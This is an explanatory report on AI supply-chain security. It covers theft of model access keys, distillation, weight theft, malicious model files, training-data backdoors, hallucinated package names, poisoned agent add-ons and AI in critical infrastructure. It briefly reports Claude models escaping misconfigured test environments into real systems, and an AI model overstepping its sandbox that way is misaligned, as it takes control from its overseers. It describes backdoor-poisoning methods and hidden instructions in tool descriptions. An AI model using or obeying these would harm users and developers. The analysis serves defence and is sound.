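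OpenAI, Mistral, PyPI and LiteLLM do not attribute any of these steps to AI. Victims can rarely tell whether attackers used AI, so these attackers may still have used it. The bug that crashed machines in March is not evidence either way, because people and models both make mistakes of that kind.

AI could still make such attacks more common. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who searched Android apps for passwords and keys could have searched public code the same way. Attackers could also use models to search thousands of projects for misconfigured pipelines.

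AI may help attackers who publish new malicious packages more than those who infect popular ones. A model can write a plausible package, with documentation and working features, in minutes. PyPI already receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, and its staff rely on outside researchers to scan them. Infecting a popular package depends more on obtaining a trusted credential, which a model's ability to write code does not provide.

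AI's role in these attacks was clearer as an entry point and as a target. The October attacker got control of LiteLLM's code through a platform for AI agents, because the company had given that platform far more access than the agents needed. Any company that lets agents change its software has to give them credentials, and can make the same mistake. Once inside LiteLLM's systems, the attacker looked mainly for keys to AI models.

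## Theft of AI access keys and attempts on unreleased models

The October LiteLLM attackers were interested in their victims' access to AI models. This fits a pattern that security researchers call "LLMjacking", in which, as Martin explains, criminals run AI services on someone else's cloud account and leave the owner with the bill. Anthropic says some criminal groups are increasingly seeking only access to AI.

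A thief can resell a stolen key, use it to run a model for free, or hide behind its owner's name. For a single attack, the free computing probably matters least, since most criminals could afford what it cost to run GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's hardest range. Cover is harder to get, because developers ban the attackers they catch and Anthropic does not offer Claude in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. Computing costs matter much more to resellers and to companies that want millions of a model's answers.

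### How stolen keys reach attackers

Thieves use automated searches to find keys that programmers have left by mistake in public code, phone apps, websites and chatbots. Anthropic says such mistakes by legitimate customers are the most common source of the stolen access that resellers use. Other thieves take keys from companies they have broken into, or infect computers with malware that collects saved logins.

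The thieves often sell keys through brokers, whose customers include attackers and unauthorised resellers. A reseller offers cheap access to AI models and passes its customers' requests through stolen keys. When one key runs out, the reseller switches to another.

Some thieves pose as resellers. One set up websites that offered discounted access to several companies' models and persuaded visitors to install malware that looked like Claude Code or a similar tool. The malware sent the visitors' logins to the thief and kept running, so if a victim reset a stolen login, it stole the new one too. GTG-50021, the Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold a different model as Claude, passed its customers' Anthropic logins on to other resellers.

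Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, which they breached. Anthropic says that all the keys in that case came from its customers' systems and that the attackers never compromised Anthropic's own systems.

*AI Security 2026* (2026), a report by the British security company Sophos, supports much of this account. Sophos found people trading keys for Claude, ChatGPT and Grok through brokers on criminal forums it monitors. It also investigated fake Claude download pages that installed a remote access trojan. The report cites another case in which attackers exploited a flaw in LiteLLM within 36 hours of its disclosure and targeted databases that held keys to AI models.

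Sophos sells protection against such attacks, but its evidence from forums doesn't depend on Anthropic's records. Still, investigators can seldom prove that an attacker used AI, which makes it hard to trace a key from a forum sale to a particular break-in or to estimate how many attacks the trade supports.

### GTG-50020's attempt to reach an unreleased model

The Russian-speaking group GTG-50020 used to attack hotel-booking and financial technology companies. In one break-in, it stole about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million for it from the victim or buyers on criminal forums.

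The group then began targeting the AI industry. It tricked an AI vendor's automated test environment into giving up the vendor's keys, then switched its own AI work to those keys and used them to continue attacking the vendor and unrelated targets.

It attacked about thirty AI companies from the same infrastructure in roughly four days. It reused one method that worked, with small changes for each company. The figure of thirty is Anthropic's count of companies attacked, and some of them may have lost nothing.

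The group's stated aim was to reach an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen ways to do so, and all of them failed. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but one likely reason is that a key only works for the models its owner is allowed to use, so keys stolen from ordinary customers would give access only to public models. To reach an unreleased model, a thief would have to target someone with early access or break into the developer itself.

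### Losses through suppliers and partners

Early access is fairly widespread because developers need outside help. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes with the safeguards off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during such tests. An outside company's misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic had identified four faulty tests, all built by the same partner.

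In those incidents, a model got out of a test environment that no attacker had entered. But an attacker who took over such an environment could have used a highly capable model that had no cyber safeguards, without needing access to Anthropic's own network.

Data contractors hold a different kind of valuable information. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The company confirmed a security breach (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026) and linked it to the March attack on LiteLLM (TechRepublic, *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*, 2026).

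After a breach at Mercor, Meta suspended its work with the company, and OpenAI and Anthropic investigated. The attackers may have obtained details of how developers train their models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). The breach also exposed personal data of people who had worked for Mercor. At least seven class-action lawsuits have been filed over data that included biometrics and screenshots of contractors' computers, according to OECD's AI-generated summary, *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026).

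In April, outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using the model since the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly used information about Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from Mercor, to guess the model's online location.

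Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access through a contractor's systems. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the company had found no sign that its core systems were affected. Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, which fits Anthropic's later statement that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models.

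If Bloomberg's account is right, a poisoned software package in March helped outsiders use a restricted model in April, through two of Anthropic's suppliers. GTG-50020 had far more hacking experience than this group needed, but it lacked a contractor's access. David Lindner, Contrast Security's security chief, thought a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also argued that if a Discord group could get in, China must have done so already, which is a guess but a reasonable one to plan for.

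Outsiders can also get in through ordinary office software. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to test Anthropic's defences under the company's programme for reporting flaws. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reported that the agents got into some sales, personnel and IT systems through third-party business software and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says they did not reach its model weights, its source code or customers' conversations with Claude.

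The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral, which sells AI security tools, of exaggerating the national security implications. Anthropic also says Cathedral spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before trying its suppliers' products (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). So the 12-hour figure may leave out much of the work.

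Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post. He said that most companies struggle with the risks of connecting outside software to their systems, but that Anthropic could have done better, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Even without weights or code, staff messages about advanced models could help an attacker the way Mercor's data reportedly helped the Discord group.

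### Copying a model through its answers

A company can copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into any systems, by sending the model a huge number of requests and training its own model on the answers. This method is called distillation, and developers often use it on their own models or with permission. Anthropic says that since February 2026 it has disrupted covert distillation campaigns against Claude by seven Chinese AI developers.

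Alibaba ran the largest campaign, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, the campaign generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek's campaign involved about 12 million exchanges in two weeks.

These companies generally reached Claude through proxy services, which open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards and also use stolen keys. Some AI developers therefore buy from the same trade that supplies criminals. Proxy services may also record and sell their users' conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such records for training.

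The most useful answers for distillation include the reasoning a model writes before it replies. Developers usually hide or summarise this reasoning, but they don't always succeed. In *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, Townsend (2026) reported that researchers at Xint had found a flaw in an OpenAI process that let them move this reasoning between models. That could make distillation cheaper.

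Distillation may also have contributed to the hacking ability of open-weight models. Before releasing GLM-5.3, which later led open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index, Z.ai turned public data on software flaws into hacking puzzles. Anthropic says Z.ai then had another American developer's best model solve the puzzles and collected the solutions. Z.ai had first tried Anthropic's Fable, but gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards made the answers less useful.

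This suggests that safeguards on a public model can protect its abilities from both copying and direct misuse, at least until the copier finds a model with weaker safeguards. It doesn't show how much of GLM-5.3's skill came from distillation, since Z.ai also does its own research and training. Anthropic competes with all of these companies, and outsiders can't check most of the account records behind its accusations.

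A distilled model is trained to imitate another model's answers, and it may be much weaker than the original on tasks those answers didn't cover. But Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can pass on dangerous cyber or biological abilities even when the answers contain little about those subjects. The original model's safeguards don't transfer with those abilities.

### Theft of model weights

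Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, so the developer has far fewer ways to respond than it does to a stolen key or a distillation campaign.

| Target of the theft | What the thief gains | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Access, through a key or login | Use of the model until someone notices | Cancel the key, monitor its use and refuse harmful requests |
| Answers, in bulk | Material for training an imitation | Block the accounts, but not recall the answers |
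| Weights | The whole model, which the thief can retrain to remove its safeguards | Nothing that affects the stolen copy |

Model weights have leaked before. In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody soon posted the weights online. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked one of Mistral's older models. Both leaks came through outsiders the developers had trusted with access, and both models were far weaker than those of 2026.

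Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* argues that Mythos greatly increased the incentive to steal Anthropic's weights. None of the developers involved in the 2026 incidents described so far has reported losing weights. OpenAI found no evidence of harm to its intellectual property after the TanStack attack, and Anthropic says neither GTG-50020 nor Cathedral reached its weights.

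Those statements are weaker evidence than they would be for keys. Using a stolen key leaves a record of requests and often produces an unexpected bill, but copying weights leaves the original in place, so the developer has to notice the copying itself. Anthropic's monitoring caught some of Cathedral's activity before the researchers reported it, but a state's hackers would probably be more careful and would not report what they had done.

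The size of a model's files offers only a little protection against theft. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, and the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates copied more than that from a single technology company. Running a frontier model also requires expensive specialised computers, which deters ordinary criminals more than governments or rival developers.

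People would notice within days if a criminal posted a frontier model's weights online, as they did with Meta's and Mistral's, but the developer might never find out if a government copied the weights for its own use.

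## Measured weaknesses in AI models, data and add-ons obtained from others

AI developers use models, training data and tools made by outsiders, as well as ordinary code. Some model files can run a program on the computer that opens them, and planted training data can give a model a hidden behaviour. Coding models also recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker can register those names. Hidden behaviours are the hardest of these problems to find, because nobody can yet read a model's weights the way a programmer reads code.

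### Model files that run code

A model file is mostly a long list of numbers, but many developers save theirs with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions that Python follows to rebuild the stored object, and these can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can add instructions that steal passwords or give the attacker remote control when the victim loads the model. According to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), security researchers have publicised this danger since 2011.

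In 2022, Hugging Face released SafeTensors, a safer format that stores only the weights, so loading a file needs very few operations. But many developers still use pickle. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 44.9% contained pickle files, and about 21% offered their models only as pickle. Most of these files are presumably harmless, but their users have got used to loading a format that can run code.

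PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building models, now blocks pickle files by default if they call functions outside an approved list, which also blocks some legitimate models. Of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, 15.4% had at least one model that PyTorch would not load under this default. Some library maintainers turn the protection off to keep their models working, which leaves users dependent on scanners.

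The largest published scan is by Protect AI, a security company whose scanner runs on Hugging Face. By 1 April 2025, the scanner had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models (*4M Models Scanned*, 2025). If each of those models has its own repository, the scanner flagged about 3.7% of repositories.

Many of the flagged models may be harmless. JFrog, which sells a competing scanner, complained that Hugging Face's existing scanners produced many false positives. For example, Kellas and colleagues report that Hugging Face's scanner marked a language model with over a million downloads as suspicious. They had to read the source code of the library behind it to establish that it was safe, which few users would do.

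Scanners also miss dangerous files. An earlier Protect AI scan of more than 400,000 models found 3,354 that used functions that can run arbitrary code, and Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. Both vendors benefit from making other scanners look weak. But Kellas and colleagues, who are mostly academics, built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners.

Their own tool works out which functions a library's models need and blocks everything else. In tests, it stopped all 84 malicious models, some of them synthetic, but loaded only 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. Users would therefore have the same reason to switch it off as they do with PyTorch's protection.

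A safer file format does not help if a model comes with separate code. New kinds of model, such as the open-weight DeepSeek-R1, often need their own Python files, which run on the user's computer once the user sets an option to trust them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 45,000 repositories with custom code across five model hubs. It found that unsafe default settings were widespread and that developers were often confused about what the option allowed. An attacker who hijacked a respected account could replace its code, and users would probably trust the new code because of the account's reputation.

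### Hidden behaviours planted through training data

A backdoor in a model is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, AISI, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested how much planted text it takes to create one. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents were intended to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.

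Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data. In that case, the number of documents needed is

$$N = \frac{fT}{L}$$

where $f$ is the share, $T$ is the number of tokens in the training data and $L$ is the average number of tokens in a poisoned document. Souly and colleagues used documents of about 1,680 tokens. If an attacker needed 0.1% of the data, as some earlier work assumed, poisoning their smallest model would take about 7,100 such documents and poisoning their largest about 155,000. Developers could then make the attack impractical simply by training on more data.

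In the experiment, larger training sets did not protect larger models, even though the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and only 0.00016% of the largest's. One possible reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the dilution. If the pattern continues, larger training sets will help attackers, because data drawn from more of the web offers more places to plant the same number of documents.

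*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the finding does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training, and they did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. In a related experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

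Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, a backdoor meant to make an agent run an attacker's command. They poisoned the initial training data of small models, then used clean data to train the models as agents. One trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, and the other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it.

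| Experiment | Largest model | Poisoned documents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 13 billion weights | 250 | Worked at every size, before post-training |
| Hu and colleagues, ordinary-text trigger | 4 billion | About 500,000 | Command on 92.7% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, rare-string trigger | 4 billion | About 500,000 | Command on 10.5% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, rare-string trigger | 4 billion | 2,500 | Command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single run |

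The agents had 32 attempts at each prompt, and one malicious command was enough to count, so the success rate for a single attempt is lower. The most alarming result also took 2,500 documents, compared with 250 in the gibberish experiment. The 2,500 documents were shorter and held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in the gibberish documents. A similar amount of text therefore produced gibberish reliably but the harmful command only rarely. The comparison is rough because the models and triggers differed, and nobody has published results for the more effective trigger at the lower dose.

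The studies disagree about whether larger models are at greater risk. When Hu and colleagues used the ordinary-text trigger, their smallest model produced the command on 13.1% of prompts and their largest on 92.7%. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, where they planted a preference for one company over a rival. After clean post-training, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

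Whether a behaviour survives later training may depend on whether that training deals with it. A preference for one company affects ordinary answers, so training on ordinary conversations can weaken it. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that clean preference training, which teaches a model which of two answers people prefer, disabled a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. That training teaches models to refuse such requests. The same kind of training hardly changed the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents, probably because it had little to do with running commands. All these models are far smaller than frontier models, which may respond differently.

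An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for comments posted on public web pages:

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.13\%$$

The first number is the share of 181,857 sampled pages that had comments. The second is the share of planted comments that remained after software extracted the page's text, and the third is the share of those that passed the quality filters. The researchers simulated the comments without affecting any real websites. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get text into 250 training documents, which is feasible with automated posting.

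Those 250 comments might not be enough, because the simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, far shorter than the documents in the gibberish experiment. To match the roughly 500,000 documents behind the 92.7% result, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages. Developers can also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish-style poison but kept about two-thirds of planted claims, so it is a weaker defense against propaganda.

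### Package names that coding models invent

A coding model generates package names by predicting likely text, so it sometimes produces a plausible name for a package that does not exist. Anyone can register an unused name on npm or PyPI for free, so an attacker can publish malware under a name that models often invent. A programmer who follows the model's advice then installs the malware, as does an agent that installs packages by itself. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

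At the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Joseph Spracklen and colleagues presented the best-known measurements of how often AI models name software packages that do not exist. They tested 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports rates of 3.6% to 5.0% for five newer models given the same prompts, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model of the five, had a rate of 4.8%. The leading open models had caught up with commercial models, which had barely improved.

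These rates depend on how they are measured. In earlier versions of the study, Churilov counted some correct code as errors, because a Python package can have a different name from the module that programmers import. Fixing this and checking names against the live registries lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The 2025 study's figures may be too high for similar reasons, since Churilov took the method from it. Stronger models have come out since the April 2026 tests, and an agent that looks up a package before recommending it could avoid many of these mistakes.

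All five models invented the same 104 package names, so a malicious package registered under one of them could reach users of several companies' models. The registries' rules block some of these names. When Churilov reported an earlier version of the list, the security company Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 npm names, and PyPI said that 41 of the PyPI names were open to registration.

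So far, few people have registered invented names. Of the 2,282 names in the study, 25 had been registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Some registrations may have been defensive. Attackers had previously published malware under at least 23 other names that the models suggested, and the registries had removed it. Churilov also accidentally left the list of shared names public for six months. There was no detectable rise in registrations, but the sample was so small that only a large rise would have been detectable.

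Those figures leave out any package that already existed when the model named it, even if it was the wrong one. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the names invented by small models running on users' own computers already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. Its 300 prompts included some designed to bait the models, so ordinary use may produce fewer such names. Checking that a package exists would not catch them. A minimum age for new packages, like the one that would have protected OpenAI from the infected Axios release, would not stop a malicious package that had been online for months.

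### Add-ons for AI agents

Users often extend their agents with skills and tool servers. A skill is a set of written instructions for a task, sometimes with scripts. A tool server connects the agent to an outside program or service, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard. Like packages, both can contain malicious code. A fake add-on can imitate a trusted product, as the fraudulent Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace did.

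An add-on can also do harm without any malicious code. An agent reads a description of each tool to decide when to use it, and an attacker can hide instructions in that description, such as an order to send private files elsewhere. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) notes that the agent cannot distinguish a server that provides such a tool from a legitimate one. The agent receives both the description and the user's request as text, and has no reliable way to tell which to obey.

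Scanners built to find harmful code can miss a malicious add-on. An instruction to read a settings file could be necessary in one add-on and the first step of a theft in another. Anyone counting malicious add-ons in a registry has to judge intent, so two careful surveys of the same registry could reach quite different totals.

Removing a malicious add-on may not end the attack if the agent has long-term memory. In one experiment that Chu cites, researchers tried to plant false memories in an agent just by sending it queries, and succeeded 98.2% of the time. False memories can influence an unrelated task weeks later, when the user has little reason to suspect the add-on.

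There is little research on these delayed attacks. Chu reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tested attacks carried from one session to another. Only seven peer-reviewed papers in the review covered MCP security. Chu mostly excluded company advisories and talks at hacker conferences, so practitioners may know more than the review shows.

### Why nobody can check a model's behaviour like code

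A hash (a checksum of a file's contents) or a signature can confirm that a model file is the one its developer released, but not that the model behaves safely. A developer may hash and sign a backdoored model without knowing about the backdoor.

A reviewer can work out what ordinary software does by reading its source code. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that reviewers cannot do this with trained weights, because a model's behaviour is spread across billions of numbers that no person wrote.

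Part of the reason is that computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its answer. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ equals 1, but $10^{16} + (-10^{16} + 1)$ equals 0, because rounding the sum in brackets drops the 1. The chips used for training do many calculations in parallel, in an order that varies slightly from run to run, and the resulting tiny differences grow over millions of training steps.

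Signed records of how a developer trained a model have the same weakness as TanStack's package attestations. An attacker who controlled the training computers could produce a backdoored model with a valid record. Cesarano and Monperrus write that such records move trust from the model to whoever vouches for it. Model signing and component lists don't reveal what a model learned, but they can still help a developer trace where it came from.

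Testing a model can also miss a backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models in Hu and colleagues' experiment averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks before post-training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. The finished agents never ran the malicious command on a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger. A tester who did not know the trigger would have had to guess it from a practically unlimited number of possibilities.

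Developers who build on other people's models run into security problems. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, used a classifier to find 312,868 security discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub, and analysed 753 of them by hand. Unsafe model loading was among the most common problems. Problems with the models or their data often had no concrete fix.

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest using hashes to verify the steps in building a model that give the same result every time, such as cleaning the data or converting a finished model to another format. Developers would then have to trust only the training step. Special hardware could record that step, or outsiders could repeat it and check that the results were statistically similar, but neither method works yet at the scale of frontier training.

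Hu and colleagues therefore consider it more practical to check what an agent does. Whatever the trigger is, a backdoored agent still has to run the attacker's command, and the company operating it can limit the agent's permissions or require a person to approve risky commands.

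## Critical infrastructure that depends on AI components

Operators of critical infrastructure can depend on AI in three ways. They can build it into the systems that run equipment or make operating decisions, use it for office work and writing software, or rely on the same model or cloud provider as the rest of their sector. Many will eventually do all three. The damage from a failure depends on where the AI is used and what goes wrong with it.

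| Where the AI is | An attacker controls it | It gives wrong answers | It stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control and decision systems | Equipment may run outside safe limits without an alarm | Staff act on bad information or shut down healthy equipment | Staff have to run the plant without it, if they still know how |
| Office and software development | The attacker gains whatever access the tool has | Faulty code or advice gets into other systems | Work slows, but equipment usually keeps running |
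| A provider that many operators share | The attacker may reach many operators at once | Many operators get the same error | Many operators lose the service together |

### AI in control systems

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and runs physical equipment, such as dams, wastewater plants and traffic signals. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives official guidance on using AI in these systems. The US agency CISA wrote it with Australia's cyber agency and seven others from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

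The agencies sort uses of AI by how close they are to the equipment. In sensors, controllers and control rooms, operators typically use predictive models, which learn from past readings to detect faults or estimate when a part will need maintenance. Large language models, which frontier AI developers sell, are more typically used on the business network, where they may analyse data exported from the plant. A frontier model is therefore more likely to draft a maintenance plan than to control a turbine. The agencies expect this division to become less clear as equipment makers add AI that can change how a plant is controlled.

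The guidance lists established and potential uses together, without figures for either, so it doesn't show how many operators already use AI this way. Some operators may not know whether they do, because some OT equipment now comes with AI built in.

A predictive model can fail without an attacker. If a factory changes its production process, a model trained on the old process may slowly become less accurate, a problem called drift. Even a fairly accurate model can also produce many false alarms. Suppose a model monitors 1,000 machines, 10 of which will fail within a month. It catches nine of those and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 healthy machines, or about 50. The model classifies about 95% of the machines correctly, but fewer than one in six of its alarms are real. Staff may start to ignore the alarms, or they may shut down working machines. The agencies therefore advise operators to compare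 the number of false alarms they expect with how often real faults occur.

An attacker can cause the same failures deliberately by tampering with the model or its data. The AI's connections can also give attackers a new way into the plant's network. An attacker who obtains the operators' training data could use it to plan a more precise attack on the equipment.

### What the agencies recommend

The agencies are firmest about safety, by which they mean preventing physical harm to people and property. They write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Language models sometimes invent facts, and their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers.

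For other functions, the agencies advise operators to limit how much AI can control equipment without human involvement. If a model adjusts the controls, the operator should set limits or use a separate sensor to trigger a human check. The agencies still urge caution, because a problem can get worse before anyone notices it.

Any process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide in advance how badly the AI has to perform before they switch, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Staff should learn to check its output against other instruments or their own senses.

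A manual fallback works only if people can still do the job, and the agencies warn that relying on AI erodes those skills. The more reliable the AI is, the less practice staff get without it, so operators probably need to schedule regular manual drills. Human approval has a similar weakness, because someone who has approved hundreds of sound recommendations may hardly read the next one.

The agencies also recommend sending data out of the plant's network to the AI, without giving the AI lasting access back in. An attacker who took over the AI could then read the data and give staff bad advice, but would not have a direct route to the equipment. The drawback is that the AI can only advise, which rules out some uses that vendors are promoting.

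Operators should ask their vendors for several things in contracts:

- a software bill of materials (a list of the components in a piece of software), and details of where any AI models are hosted
- a warning if the vendor finds that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
- the ability to switch AI features off
- products that can work on site, without a constant connection to the internet or the vendor's cloud

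The last two would help most during an outage. A large energy company can probably negotiate such terms, but a small water utility may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

The agencies want operators to first ask whether an established technology would do the job. In their fictional example, a company considers using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The risk they identify is that the company might replace equipment too early, which would waste money but probably not hurt anyone.

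All of this advice is voluntary. It rests on engineering judgement, and the agencies describe no incident in which AI caused a failure at a plant. They also acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit ordinary IT, and that methods for explaining a model's decisions may not be good enough for OT.

### NIST's planned profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing a profile, a version of its general framework for managing AI risks that is adapted to critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) set out the plan in April 2026. The profile is meant to help operators tell AI developers and other suppliers what they need from a system in terms specific enough to act on.

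Those needs include deterministic behaviour, where the same input always produces the same result. This is hard to get from language models as companies normally run them. Operators also need systems that fail safely and degrade gracefully, losing some functions without failing completely. In one of NIST's examples, an AI system does less when conditions get worse and alerts human supervisors so they can take over.

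NIST is more encouraging about AI than the joint guidance is. It wants to give operators "increased confidence to deploy AI agents", and its examples include agents that respond to cyberattacks on their own within tested limits. The two positions are compatible if such an agent works only on the business network. In a plant, an agent that disconnects a computer to stop an intruder could also stop the pump that the computer controls.

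In the concept note, which sets no requirements, NIST asks operators how they use AI, which existing rules are hard to apply to it, and where practical guidance is missing.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied the accusation, according to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026). Binance's AI tool had helped the hackers reach two of the computers they needed.

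*Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) summarises Binance's account. In June, an engineer on the team that looks after Binance's cryptocurrency wallets clicked on a malicious search advertisement and downloaded an infected copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs. Binance noticed and replaced the computer and the engineer's credentials, but the hackers had already learned what work the engineer and others on the team did.

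In September, the hackers contacted a second engineer through a genuine job site. They held two fake interviews and got the engineer to download an "assignment" containing malware onto a work computer. On 20 October, they used that computer and the internal AI tool to take over the computers of the wallet engineer and a third engineer. The wallet engineer's computer held a token for deploying software. Nine days later, the hackers used credentials stolen from the third engineer's computer to run their own program.

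The program moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, and transfers of other currencies continued for almost four hours. Binance's response led to the freezing of about $2.85 billion. The company says it is repaying customers and has rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considers the AI tool the only new element of the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he described the other steps as classic, such as a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model", he said. He called the hack the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a victim's own AI.

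Binance put more emphasis on the attackers' sophistication, describing "zero-day malware" that its security software missed and an advanced way of authorising transactions. Having just lost billions, it had an obvious reason to describe its attackers as exceptional. Segal's argument doesn't require the malware to have been simple, because skilled people could have written it without AI. He did not claim to know whether they had.

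Ten days before the hackers hijacked Binance's AI tool, an attacker had got into LiteLLM through an AI agent platform with too much access. The published accounts of the Binance theft are less specific than LiteLLM's about what the AI tool normally did or how the hackers used it to reach two more computers. The hackers may have persuaded a model to do something harmful, or the tool may have had broad access that any intruder could use. Binance's decision to rebuild the access controls suggests that permissions were at least part of the problem.

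Training a model to refuse suspicious requests would help prevent the first case but not the second, while narrower permissions would help prevent both. The joint guidance on OT also recommends logging an AI system's actions under a separate identity so that investigators can tell them apart from an employee's, a measure that would be equally useful in an office.

Segal also advised programmers to run unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that they can delete afterwards. He said companies should promise not to punish employees who report that they ran something dangerous while looking for another job. Otherwise, an employee who suspects that an interview was fake has a good reason to keep quiet. Segal said he did not know whether this had happened at Binance.

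### When many operators share one supplier

Binance's tool gave attackers a way into one company, but a supplier shared across a sector can expose the whole sector, even if it is at least as reliable as the suppliers it replaced.

Suppose ten operators each depend on an AI service that is down on 1% of days, and each day without it costs an operator $1 million. On average, $10 \times 0.01 = 0.1$ operators are without service on any given day, so their combined expected loss is $100,000 a day, whether they have ten suppliers or one.

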